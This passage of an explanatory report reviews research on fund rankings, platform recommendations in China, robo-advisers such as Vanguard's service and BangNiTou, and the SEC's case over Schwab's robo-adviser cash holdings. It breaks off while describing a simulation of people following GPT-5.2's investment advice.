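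Benchmarks now matter more. The CSRC's guidelines, *公开募集证券投资基金业绩比较基准指引* (2026), apply to fund sellers and rating agencies as well as managers, and require managers to control how far their investments stray from the benchmark. According to an official explanation of the guidelines, sellers hadn't used benchmarks effectively and some funds had drifted from their stated style. The plan also includes linking managers' pay to benchmark-adjusted returns, according to China Daily's *China seeks to enhance rules for mutual fund performance benchmarks* (2025). This should weaken the incentive to chase a place on the list but won't remove it, since a fund with extra market risk also tends to beat its benchmark when shares rise. China also drafted rules to tie managers' bonuses to long-term results and curb the promotion of star managers, as Yue and Quan (2026) reported in *China’s Mutual Fund Industry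 Faces Overhaul After a Banner 2025*. In April 2026, the fund industry's association issued its guidelines on how fund companies assess performance, according to Huanqiu's *公募基金改革一周年交出亮眼答卷* (2026).

Rankings also influence how providers manage products other than funds. Chinese banks sell savings-like "wealth management" products through their own apps, and Zhang and Li (2026), in *银行理财打榜逻辑催生套利秘籍*, describe how some providers raised the short-term returns of small new products to climb the rankings and attract money. One customer put 8,900 yuan into a product that her bank's app recommended, with a displayed return of 2.39% a year, and had earned 16 yuan after more than a month. Since February 2026, rules have banned financial institutions from luring customers with manipulated performance or misleading displays.

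New rules on sales charges took effect in January 2026 and should save investors about 30 billion yuan a year, according to Huanqiu's *基金销售新规六举措切实让利投资者*. The purchase charge on an active share fund falls from 1.5% to 0.8% before discounts, which matters little to users of apps that already charged 0.15%. Two other changes may affect these users more. The fee investors pay when they cash out of a fund now goes to the fund, so sellers no longer profit from it by persuading clients to switch funds. Investors also stop paying the annual sales service fee after holding a fund for a year, except in money market funds.

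China still allows revenue sharing, which Britain has banned. A seller can receive up to half of a fund's management fee on individual investors' money for as long as they stay invested. A platform therefore has a reason to keep clients in their funds, but it can also earn more from funds that charge higher fees.

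## Do investors who follow automatic recommendations search less and earn less?

Investors on China's apps put large sums into the funds at the top of the lists, but we can't tell from fund totals what each buyer did or how they fared. A list may save investors hours of reading, or it may stop them searching before they find a cheaper or safer fund. Which is more likely depends partly on how much they gain from their own research.

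### What is shopping around worth?

Index funds that track the same index earn almost the same return before fees. Yet in *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Hortacsu and Syverson (2004) found that there are many American funds tracking the S&P 500 and that their fees vary widely, as in the rest of the industry. They attribute this to the cost of searching and to differences between funds that have nothing to do with the portfolio, such as service.

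Searching takes time and effort, and the reward depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose five such funds charge 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.9% a year, and a saver with $10,000 has found the one that charges 0.7%. Reading about one of the others, picked at random, would save an average of (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.3% a year, or $30. If the saver thinks that isn't worth the effort, they buy the 0.7% fund and pay $60 a year more than they would for the cheapest one. For someone with $1,000 the expected gain is only $3, so people with little money have good reason to stop early.

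A list with either the cheapest fund or the highest past return at the top would spare this person the reading, but only the list with the cheapest fund at the top would also save them the $60.

People overpay even when searching takes little effort. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) gave people the prospectuses of four S&P 500 index funds and asked them to divide $10,000 among the funds. They paid some participants, chosen at random, according to how their portfolios did. Participants couldn't get advice or any other service from the funds, so they had no good reason to pay a higher fee, but most did. When the experimenters made the fees easy to see, participants moved towards the cheaper funds, but more than 80% still didn't put all their money in the cheapest.

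When the experimenters instead highlighted each fund's average annual return since its launch, participants moved towards the funds with higher returns. For funds that track the same index, this return depends mostly on the launch date. A fund that opened just after a crash looks much better than one that opened just before it, though an investor who buys either today will earn the same before fees. People with more financial knowledge paid lower fees, and those who chose expensive funds suspected that they were making a mistake, as Choi and colleagues also found.

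A list of top performers therefore draws attention to the kind of number that misled people in this experiment. Many investors look for that number unprompted. In a survey by Tsinghua University and Ant Fortune (2023), *基民理财行为及投教偏好调研报告*, 61% of Chinese fund investors said they mainly look at past performance when choosing a fund. If a list cut their research short, they would mostly be skipping a comparison of past returns.

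### Do recommendations replace searching?

The best evidence on whether recommendations make people search less comes from online shopping. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment with 555,800 customers of a large online shop, which switched off homepage personalisation for a random group of them. The homepage then showed that group less relevant products, and they searched more and bought more through the search bar. In categories such as clothing, they saw 90% fewer recommended products and looked at 9% more products in their search results.

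Recommendations can also prompt searching. The same change showed customers about four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture as before, and they viewed 20% more of these products through search. The researchers think a good recommendation saves people from having to search for something they already want, but can also give them ideas about things they hadn't thought of.

Customer ratings are a reasonable guide to buying a coat, but a fund's recent return is a much weaker guide to buying a fund. The buyer of a coat also soon finds out whether it's any good, while an investor may never learn what the alternatives would have earned.

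### Five funds at the side of the page

Zhu, He and Hu studied how investors respond to automatic lists of recommended funds in *The Dark Side of Algorithms* (2023), which they revised later that year as *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*. Their data come from one of the world's five largest e-commerce companies, which also sells funds. The revised version covers 12,441 randomly chosen customers, every fund purchase and sale they made there in 2015 and 2016, and 2,999 funds.

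When a customer opened a fund's page, the right-hand side showed the five funds of the same type that had earned the most over the previous year. Everyone saw the same five on the same day. Employees told the researchers that the list was meant to make customers trade often, which is a conflict of interest because frequent trading raises the platform's profits.

Comparing listed funds with the rest would exaggerate the effect of the list, since funds with high returns attract buyers anyway. As in the Robinhood study, the researchers looked only at cases close to a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. On a given day, the fifth-best bond fund might have returned 12.4% over the year and the sixth-best 12.3%. That gap is mostly luck, but only the fifth-best fund is on the list. If customers cared only about returns, purchases would fall gradually from each rank to the next. A sudden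 drop between fifth and sixth place suggests that being on the list increases a fund's sales.

In simplified form, the model is:

log(purchases) = β × listed + f(annual return) + controls

*Listed* is 1 for a fund on the list and 0 for one that just missed it. The curve *f* captures the gradual effect of higher returns, and the controls include fees, fund size, fund type and the month. β is the size of the jump at the cutoff. Comparing fifth place with sixth would be the cleanest test, but it leaves few purchases to study, so the researchers compared funds in places 3 to 5 with funds in places 6 to 8. They estimated β at 0.055, which they convert to 5.6% more purchases.

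| Funds compared | Difference in purchases |
|---|---|
| Places 3–5 (listed) and 6–8 (not listed) | +5.6% |
| Place 5 (listed) and 6 (not listed) | +2.9% |
| Place 4 and 5 (both listed) | −1.2% (not significant) |
| Place 6 and 7 (neither listed) | +0.8% (not significant) |
| Places 3–5 and 6–8, using a model designed for counts | +49% |

The third and fourth rows are placebo tests. Moving up one place made no clear difference unless the move put the fund on the list, which is good evidence that the list caused some purchases.

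The size of the effect is much less certain. The earlier version of the study reports that a fund near the cutoff had an average of 0.34 purchases a day from the sampled customers, so on at least two days in three nobody bought it. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have altered the zeros, most likely by adding 1 to every count. That shrinks percentage differences. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 purchases a day is an increase of a third, but a rise from 1.3 to 1.4 is only 8%. The Poisson regression, which models counts directly, doesn't need this adjustment and gives an effect almost nine times as large. The researchers use it only to confirm that the effect is positive, but its estimate is probably closer to the truth than 5.6%.

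### Buyers of listed funds did less research

The platform also recorded customers' clicks, and the researchers used the time between clicks to measure how long each customer spent on every fund they looked at in the three days before a purchase. People who bought a listed fund looked at as many funds as people who bought one that had just missed the list, but spent about 65 seconds less on each. Their total research time was about 22 minutes shorter, although that difference is only marginally significant.

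The time between clicks is a crude measure of search, because a customer who leaves a page open while doing something else appears to be studying the fund. The earlier version of the study instead counted clicks in the seven days before a purchase. It also found less search for listed funds, with 67 clicks before purchases of listed funds and 74 before purchases of the others.

*The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors* also reports that customers spent less time researching alternatives of the same type, by 45 seconds per fund, but not the fund they bought. The estimated cut for the fund they bought was larger, at 115 seconds, and misses statistical significance only because it is less precise, so the results don't support that distinction.

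It is also unclear whether the list reduced people's research or whether people who do little research tend to buy from lists. Yuan and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because the shop chose at random who saw worse recommendations, whereas the fund platform showed everyone the same list.

### What buyers earned

To measure returns, the researchers followed 4,618 investments from the first purchase until the customer had sold everything, or to the end of 2016 if they hadn't, and compared the money that came out with the money that went in. Buyers of listed funds earned less by 0.895, a figure that both versions of the study give in basis points. If that unit is right, the difference would be 0.9 yuan on a 10,000-yuan investment, too little to matter to investors.

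The reported unit, basis points, is almost certainly wrong. The estimate's standard error of 0.452 across 4,618 investments implies that individual returns had a standard deviation of about 15 units. If the units were basis points, nearly all customers would have earned within about 0.3% of one another, in two years when Chinese share prices soared and crashed. A standard deviation of 15 percentage points is plausible, and would make the loss about 0.9 percentage points, or 90 yuan on 10,000. Customers held a fund for an average of 3.3 months, so someone who kept moving from one listed fund to the next would have lost about 3 percentage points a year.

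No corrected figure has appeared yet. Hu (2023) listed the study as a working paper in December 2023. *The Effect of Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, Hu's undated seminar abstract for what seems to be a later version, repeats that buyers of recommended funds earned significantly less, but gives no numbers.

Even the 0.9-point estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 1.8 points. It also leaves out the charges for buying and selling, because the researchers used fund prices. According to Hu's abstract, customers held recommended funds for a shorter time, so they would have paid those charges more often.

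A more serious problem is that customers choose whether to buy the funds that the platform's rule puts on the list, so the method is better suited to explaining purchases than returns. If the list attracts people who panic easily, buyers of listed funds will earn less even if those funds are as good as the others. The model adjusts for a customer's broad income and education group, but not for temperament or experience.

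The buyers whom the list persuaded probably can't account for the whole gap either. If the list raised purchases by 5.6%, it persuaded about five in every hundred buyers of a listed fund. If the other 95 did as well as people who bought unlisted funds, those five would have to have earned about 17 points less to pull the average down by 0.9. If the list raised purchases by 49%, it persuaded a third of the buyers, and each would have to have earned only 2.7 points less. The listed funds themselves probably also did worse, which would have hurt everyone who held them.

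### Boom, crash and a misleading comparison

Funds in places 3 to 5 had gained 57% on average over the previous year, and those in places 6 to 8 had gained 45%, so the two groups were less alike than the method ideally requires. In a boom, the funds that rise fastest often carry the most market risk, and they also fall furthest in a crash like China's in 2015. The researchers controlled for each fund's official risk level, but that is a rough category. Some of the 0.9 points may come from holding riskier funds at a bad time, and the same list might have looked good in two years of steadily rising prices.

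The earlier version of the study handled this better in one respect, by subtracting the average return of funds of the same type over the same days. Buyers of listed funds still earned less, but the difference was only marginally significant.

*The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors* also argues that listed funds did worse after customers bought them. Three months after a fund appeared on the list, its one-year return had fallen by an average of 23 points, from 57% to 34%. For funds just below the cutoff, it had fallen by 14 points, from 45% to 31%. The paper treats these falls as poor returns for people who bought at the time.

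But a one-year return can drop without anyone losing money. Suppose a fund's price was 100 yuan a year ago, 120 yuan nine months ago and 157 yuan today, so its one-year return is 57%. If the price doesn't move for the next three months, the one-year return will drop to 31%, because it will be measured from 120 yuan instead of 100. Somebody who buys today will have lost nothing. The larger fall for listed funds may only mean that they had an unusually good quarter a year earlier. To find out what buyers earned, the researchers would have needed each fund's return over the three months after the purchase.

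Their evidence on when people sold is also weak. They calculated what each customer would have gained or lost by selling three months later. Waiting would have cost buyers of listed funds 1.6% on average and buyers of the other funds 3.3%. Both groups sold before prices fell, and the second avoided a bigger fall, which the researchers interpret as better timing. In the earlier version, they assumed a delay of six months, and waiting would have earned the two groups 17.5% and 9.8%. The result reverses when the assumed delay changes, which suggests that the test mostly reflects what the market happened to do next. Hu's later abstract no longer mentions the timing of sales.

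### Were poorer and less educated investors hurt more?

According to the study, the list did the most harm to customers of low socioeconomic status. Customers had to fill in a questionnaire when they opened an account, and the researchers used it to score their income, education and debts and divide them into groups of low, medium and high status.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 9,657 | 1,855 | 929 |
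| Extra purchases of listed funds | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Difference in return, percentage points | −1.1 (± 0.9) | −1.1 (± 1.6) | +1.6 (± 3.9) |
| Difference in research time per fund, seconds | −82 (± 76) | +14 (± 105) | +11 (± 120) |

(The figures after ± are 95% margins of error, and the returns use the corrected unit.)

Because only the low-status group had a statistically significant loss, the researchers conclude that only those investors suffered. But the estimated loss for the medium group is practically the same, and falls short of significance because it is based on 886 investments, compared with 3,221 for the low group. The high-status group may have gained, but the margin of error is so wide that it could also have lost more than the others. The groups differ more in research time, but the gap between the low and medium groups is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers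 usually look for a gap of about twice the standard error.

The purchase figures have a different flaw. If the researchers added 1 to every count, a group that buys more often will show a larger percentage effect even when the list influences every group equally. Low-status customers made 3.6 times as many of the investments in the returns analysis as medium-status customers, but the list's effect on their purchases was only twice as large. The list may have influenced them less in proportion to how much they bought.

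The groups may not mean much. In the earlier version, 7,731 of 10,000 customers had an unstable income and exactly 7,731 borrowed from friends, while 710 had a high, stable income and 710 had money left over. The counts for the answers in between also match, so "income" and "debts" almost certainly come from a single question. It is also hard to believe that three-quarters of the people buying funds were living on loans from friends. Some may have tapped the first answer to get through a compulsory form, in which case the low-status group includes impatient people as well as poor ones.

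The researchers suggest that lists of high returns make less sophisticated investors overconfident, but other evidence points towards pessimism. In an experiment in *Socioeconomic Status and Learning from Financial Information*, participants of low socioeconomic status were more pessimistic about shares than others and less likely to invest in them. Investors who doubt their own judgement might well buy from a platform's list and sell at the first bad news, so this behaviour doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

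Most American households of low socioeconomic status own no shares, so their alternative to buying a recommended fund may be not investing at all. Zhu and colleagues compare people who bought one high-ranking fund with people who bought another. Their study therefore can't show whether a list that gets a nervous saver to invest for the first time does them good. That would depend on whether they stay invested for longer than three months.

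### Funds that Alipay recommends

Hao, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a more favourable result in *Do platform recommendations in the fund market work*, a study of 1,295 funds on Alipay, Ant Group's payment app. Some of the funds were tagged as recommended. These funds attracted more money once they were tagged, as listed funds did on the other platform, but investing in them earned significantly higher returns than investing in untagged funds.

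Both results could be true, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Hao and colleagues compared tagged funds with untagged funds in general, many of which are mediocre. The other study compared funds near the top of a ranking with funds slightly further down, and all of these funds had already done extremely well. A list could easily pick funds that are better than average but no better for its users than the next few funds.

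The recommendations may also contain different information. A one-year ranking uses a single number, while Alipay may choose its tagged funds on broader grounds, such as cost or a manager's longer record. If so, its tag is closer to the British platforms' expert lists, whose funds also beat the rest. Hao and colleagues found that the tag had less effect on a fund whose star rating was already attracting money. In Britain, the expert picks that did best were those on which the platform and Morningstar agreed, so Alipay's tag may work mainly by pointing people to funds that a rating would also have favoured.

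A fund's return can also be very different from what its investors earn. Suppose a tagged fund's price rises from 100 to 130 and then falls to 117. One person invests 1,000 yuan at the start and makes 170. Nine others notice the fund after its rise, invest 1,000 yuan each at 130, and lose 100 each. The fund gained 17%, but its ten investors lost 730 yuan in total. Zhu and colleagues measured what customers received, which includes the effect of their bad timing. A study of fund returns leaves that effect out, so it can show that the platform chose well without showing that its customers benefited.

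Finally, the results depend on the period studied, because funds that do well together tend to fall back together. Following recommendations will look profitable in a study that ends before the reversal and unprofitable in one that covers a crash. Ideally, researchers would test each kind of recommendation in the same way over several market cycles, and measure customers' returns as well as the funds'.

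### Personalised help

The lists and tags discussed so far are the same for every customer. *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors* attributes this to American and Chinese rules that reserve personal investment advice for licensed advisers. In practice the distinction is less clear, because Ant Group and Tencent both choose different funds for different users. Their published tests don't cover what those users earned.

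Tsinghua University's fintech institute (2023), in *金融科技服务对投资者收益行为影响分析*, studied how services on a Chinese fund platform, from plain information to help with investment decisions, related to customers' returns. Customers who used the services about ten more times in a month earned 0.041% more the following month, or about 0.5% a year (50 yuan on 10,000). Services that helped people decide what to do seemed more useful than those that only gave facts.

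The extra return came mainly from taking more risk and diversifying more. Better diversification is a real gain, and the institute reports that returns also improved after adjusting for risk. Customers who used the services still chased trends, gambled on long shots, and sold their winners while holding on to their losers. People who consult an app more often may also be more interested in investing, which could explain some of the difference.

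Help from someone who sells funds can also be advertising. *Social Media Livestreaming Investor Information or Persuasion* (2025) examined live broadcasts that sellers present as education for fund investors. The broadcasts brought in more money when the speakers were more attractive, used more positive language and sounded more excited, none of which shows whether the fund is good. The researchers concluded that the broadcasts work mainly by persuasion. A personalised feed could persuade more efficiently if the platform trains it on what each user tends to buy. Only a test that randomly assigns the feed and follows people's accounts for years would show whether they end up richer.

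## Do robo-advisers improve on what investors do alone?

A robo-adviser picks a whole portfolio and usually buys and rebalances it, so the client has less to research and fewer chances to make mistakes. In the main studies, the people who gained most had poorly diversified portfolios before they signed up. Much of the gain was lower risk, and the evidence that clients end up with more money is weaker.

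### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client fills in a questionnaire about their goals, their income, when they will need the money and how they would react to losing some of it. The software converts the answers into a risk score, and the score into a mix of assets. The basic method is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It looks for the best trade-off between a portfolio's expected return and its variance, which is the square of its volatility. In one common version, the software chooses the mix with the highest value of:

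expected return − (A ÷ 2) × variance

Here A measures the client's aversion to risk and comes from the risk score. With only two assets, shares and bonds, the best proportion to hold in shares is:

w = (Rs − Rb + A × (Vb − C)) ÷ (A × (Vs + Vb − 2C))

Rs and Rb are the expected returns on shares and bonds, Vs and Vb are their variances, and C is their covariance, which measures how far they move together. Suppose the firm expects shares to return 7% a year with a volatility of 16%, bonds to return 3% with a volatility of 5%, and the two to move independently, so that C is 0. For a client with A = 4, w = (0.04 + 4 × 0.0025) ÷ (4 × 0.0281) = 0.44, so 44% of the money goes into shares.

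| Risk aversion (A) | Shares | Bonds | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 27% | 73% | 4.1% | 5.6% |

The answer depends heavily on the firm's forecasts. If it expected shares to return 8% instead of 7%, the client with A = 4 would hold 53% in shares, almost as much as a client with A = 3 would hold under the 7% forecast. Clients can rarely check these assumptions, because firms usually keep the details secret.

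The software then fills each part of the mix with a cheap fund, typically an ETF, and rebalances when prices move. If the client with A = 4 invests $10,000 and shares rise by 20% while bonds stay flat, shares make up 49% of the portfolio. The software sells about $490 of shares and buys bonds to bring shares back to 44%.

A ranking rates each fund separately, so the top five funds may all hold the same kind of shares and fall together. Mean-variance software can choose a fund with a modest return because that fund tends to hold up when the others fall. The review *Robo-Advising* groups other differences between services under four headings: how far they tailor the portfolio, whether the client can override it, whether the client must approve each trade, and how much contact the client has with a human adviser.

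### Too few shares in the portfolio

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015 for portfolios of individual shares. The tool loads the client's holdings, uses three years of daily prices to estimate how the shares move together, and can add up to 15 heavily traded shares. It then proposes the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. The client makes the final decision and can carry out all the trades with one click.

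Clients who had held only one or two shares roughly doubled the number they held, on average. Their portfolios became much less volatile and did better relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten shares ended up with fewer and paid more in trading fees, but their returns didn't improve. Across all users, monthly fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%. The brokerage offered the tool free, so it made its money from the extra trading fees, most of which came from the clients who gained least.

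The tool also weakened some bad habits. Users had tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, and this tendency shrank by about 30%.

People who use such a tool may already have decided to reorganise their investments, and would have changed their portfolios anyway. To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage asked its human advisers to phone clients and promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients the advisers phoned that day but did not reach. The less diversified clients again bought more shares, and the bad habits again weakened. But volatility no longer fell, even among clients who had held only one or two shares.

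This is a serious gap, because lower risk is the main benefit diversification should bring. The phone test isn't fully random either, since it leaves out people who answered the call but didn't use the tool. The journal version, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), still reports lower volatility and better returns for undiversified investors.

Another weakness of the tool's design is that it estimates how shares move together from only three years of prices. D'Acunto and colleagues note that it probably favours shares that have risen a lot in that time. It may therefore chase performance much as a ranking by past returns does, though it spreads the money more widely.

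### What Vanguard's clients gained

Most American robo-advisers use funds and trade without asking the client each time. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied the largest of them, Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service. A human adviser explains the plan before the client signs up, and an algorithm then runs the portfolio, checking it every quarter. The study covers more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments and joined between 2015 and 2017. Their portfolios changed a lot:

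| | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash and money market funds | 19% | 2% |
| Average expense ratio | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Clients' average Sharpe ratio rose by 16.1%. Volatility fell by 15.8%, while expected returns fell only slightly.

Clients also paid more with the service. It charges up to 0.30% a year on top of the funds' expenses, which raised the total from 0.23% to 0.40%. The median client had $407,652 invested, so the increase cost about $690 a year. Rossi and Utkus estimate that the service saved each client six hours, worth about $450 a year, which doesn't cover the extra cost by itself.

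Robo-advisers probably do improve on the portfolios investors choose alone. An investor who expected to earn 4 percentage points a year more than cash could expect about 4.6 points at the same risk if their Sharpe ratio rose by 16%. On the median portfolio, the extra 0.6 points is worth about $2,600 a year. This example holds risk constant, whereas most of the real clients' gain came as lower risk.

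The size of the improvement also depends on the benchmark. Rossi and Utkus measured risk against a global share index, so a portfolio of only American shares counts as poorly diversified. This is partly why moving clients' money abroad improves their score.

The people who stood to gain most were the most likely to join and the least likely to leave, so the average probably overstates what a typical investor would gain. Rossi and Utkus call their results "descriptive rather than causal". They have one good argument against the objection that clients were about to improve their portfolios anyway: an algorithm the clients had never seen chose the new portfolios. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant to the company.

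The study compares clients with their own earlier investing, not with people who bought a target-date fund, which does much the same job without a separate advisory fee. For a saver whose only goal is retirement, a cheap target-date fund might bring most of the same gains for less.

### Smaller accounts

Vanguard's service required at least $50,000, which excluded most people with modest savings. Reher and Sokolinski studied what happened when a large American robo-adviser lowered its minimum. Hao, Hu and colleagues report in *Beyond Performance* that participation among middle-class households more than doubled and that their investments did better afterwards. Poorer households didn't join, because the new minimum was still too high. An earlier study, *Automated Financial Management*, compared ordinary brokerage accounts with the portfolios that a robo-adviser would have given their owners.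 Rossi and Utkus report that the automated portfolios were more diversified.

In China, the minimum investment can be less than 1/300 of Vanguard's. BangNiTou ("help you invest"), a joint venture of Vanguard and Ant Group, opened inside the Alipay app in April 2020. Its minimum is 800 to 1,000 yuan (about $114 to $143), and it charges up to 0.5% a year. Hao, Hu and colleagues studied 74,090 people who signed up in the second half of 2020. The median age of these users was 29, and the median user had 24,272 yuan in total on Alipay.

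Most of these users also kept investing for themselves, so the researchers could compare each person's two accounts over the same months. The robo-adviser put more than 60% of its fund holdings in index funds, about twice the proportion in the users' own accounts. Equity funds made up about 60% of its holdings, compared with 70% to 80% of the users' own. Its portfolios were less volatile, and 60% of them had a higher Sharpe ratio than the same user's own account.

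But the robo-adviser's accounts earned less than the users' own accounts over those months, even after the researchers allowed for the different mix of equity and bond funds. The follow-up lasted at most eight months, and the data end in March 2021. Less risky portfolios normally fall behind when prices are rising, as they were for most of that time. A few months can't show whether the robo-adviser would have made up the difference in a slump.

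The sums were also small. Half the users invested 1,026 yuan or less with the robo-adviser, barely more than the minimum, and the median user gave it 2.4% of their money on Alipay. If it had earned 5 percentage points a year more than they did, the gain on 1,026 yuan would have been about 51 yuan a year. Users may also have treated it as the safe part of their savings and taken some risk with the rest, which would make the comparison between the two accounts less fair.

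The more interesting result is that, after joining, users spread the other 97.6% of their money, which they invested themselves, more widely than similar people who hadn't joined. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is large for financial education. To check that this wasn't just a matter of who signed up, Hao, Hu and colleagues used pop-up advertisements that Alipay had shown to randomly chosen users, and estimated an even larger effect. This is better evidence than comparing people who chose to join with people who didn't, although an advertisement might also change how people invest without their joining. The study tested what users learned, so it doesn't settle whether the robo-adviser earned them more.

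Users learned partly by imitation. Those who read the robo-adviser's quarterly reports bought more of the funds it held. Its portfolio is therefore also a list of recommended funds, which matters because Alipay sells funds. One of the researchers works for Ant Group.

The Chinese users had been doing better than other investors before they joined, while the Americans who joined Vanguard's service had tended to do worse. Self-selection can therefore bias a study in either direction, and a correction that works for one service may be wrong for another.

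Alipay also has an assistant called Zhixiaobao, which answers questions and reviews customers' portfolios but doesn't trade for them. In its study of about 280,000 fund investors, the Institute for Fintech Research at Tsinghua University found that using the assistant's advice features about one standard deviation more was followed by a small extra return of 0.066% the next month, or about 0.8% a year. The researchers think the assistant didn't correct bad habits such as trend-chasing partly because it only advises, while a robo-adviser decides what the customer holds.

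### Will people follow a machine's advice?

Advice helps only investors who follow it. Rossi and Utkus describe a 2012 study in which Bhattacharya and colleagues offered unbiased advice to German households that would have benefited from it, and very few followed it. Services that trade automatically don't need clients to act on each recommendation, but clients still have to sign up and stay.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether a human being makes people more willing to follow a machine. In autumn 2021 they approached customers in two branches of a German savings bank. Each of the 130 customers in the final sample received €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten personal loans, and knew that one of their decisions might be paid out for real. They decided once without advice and again after receiving it. Customers were assigned at random to one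 of three groups:

- Advice from AI alone.
- Advice from a banker who had worked with the AI.
- The same advice as the second group, but the researchers said only that it came from a banker.

The bankers had changed some of the AI's recommendations without making them measurably more or less accurate. Customers were still 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from AI alone. On the four loans for which the two kinds of advice were identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from AI alone. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who also knew about the AI. The banker's involvement seems to be what persuaded people, and in a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues traced the effect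 mainly to emotional trust. The effect was strongest for risky loans.

The paper also reports that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher with a banker involved. The researchers added 1 to each payoff and took logarithms, so loans that paid back nothing weigh very heavily in that figure. If a default wiped out the whole €100, and customers who didn't invest kept theirs, the result would equal about eight fewer total losses in every hundred decisions, or roughly €8 per loan. That is still a useful gain, but it depends on the advice being good, and Yang and colleagues point out that a trusted banker would make bad advice more persuasive too. The customers were also choosing loans with money they had been given, so people choosing funds for their own savings may behave differently.

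Human contact may matter more after a client has joined. Rossi, Utkus and Walther (2025) studied a service that manages portfolios automatically and assigns clients to human advisers almost at random. Whether a client stayed depended partly on the adviser they were assigned, especially when markets fell. A client who sells everything and leaves during a slump can lose more than years of lower fees would save. The Indian and Chinese studies each cover less than two years, which is too short to show how many clients would do this.

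### Where the firm's interests still differ

Robo-advisers can recommend funds without commissions, but their owners decide which funds they can choose from. A fund company's robo-adviser can fill portfolios with the company's own funds. This does little harm if those funds are among the cheapest, as Vanguard's index funds are, but more if a rival sells a nearly identical fund for less.

Trading firms also pay some brokers to send them customers' orders, an arrangement called payment for order flow. This gives the broker a reason to choose the firm that pays most, even if another would give customers a slightly better price. The cost to a robo-adviser's clients is probably small if the robo-adviser trades only a few times a year. The Indian tool shows that a firm can also gain from the trading itself, without outside payment.

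Cash holdings can be a robo-adviser's most expensive conflict of interest, as the SEC's case against Charles Schwab shows. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee and advertised that it had no hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held, but its own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would earn them less money for the same risk.

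Schwab's own bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount of cash was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

Keeping part of a client's portfolio in low-interest cash can replace a fee. Suppose a client has $50,000, with 10% in cash that pays 0.5% a year, while a bond fund of similar risk would pay 3%. The client loses 2.5% of $5,000, or $125 a year. That is 0.25% of the whole portfolio, which equals the median fee of American robo-advisers. With 30% in cash, the loss would be $375 a year, or 0.75%. In both cases, the client's statement shows no fee.

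In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, of which $135 million was a penalty and about $52 million was profit from the conduct plus interest. The SEC said the money would go to harmed clients. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. Six days before the announcement, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action that accused the service of breaching its fiduciary duty, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for 186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

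The SEC's case was about what Schwab told its clients, and the settlement didn't stop the company from holding their money in cash. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the company urges new clients to understand the role of cash and how Schwab earns income from it. Clients can work out the cost as in the example above, but only if they know what the cash pays and what else they could have earned on it. Clients of a firm that charges an open fee of 0.25% don't need to do this calculation.

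## Do AI chatbots give sound investment advice, and can they steer people to worse funds?

Unlike a robo-adviser, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT will discuss any fund in ordinary language, often for free, but the user has to do the buying. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors by the polling company Opinium, in which 54% had used AI to get information about investments and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Fewer investors seem to act on what AI tells them so far. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites figures showing that 19% of retail investors in 13 countries, and 30% in the US, use AI tools to choose or change their investments.

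### A lifetime of following ChatGPT

Most tests of chatbot advice use questions that researchers wrote, which tend to be clearer and more complete than what ordinary people type. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, instead asked 1,000 American adults to write their own questions, and kept 952 after removing those that were too vague or looked AI-generated. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest.

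The researchers then simulated people who put such questions to GPT-5.2, a ChatGPT model, every year of their adult lives and did what it recommended:

1. A model of American earnings, job losses, taxes and market returns gives a simulated person an age, an income and some savings.
2. The program finds a question from a survey respondent in a similar position and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
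3. GPT-5.2 answers. A second language model turns the answer into amounts to spend and to put in safe assets, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
4. The model draws a year of income and returns, and the person asks again with the new figures.

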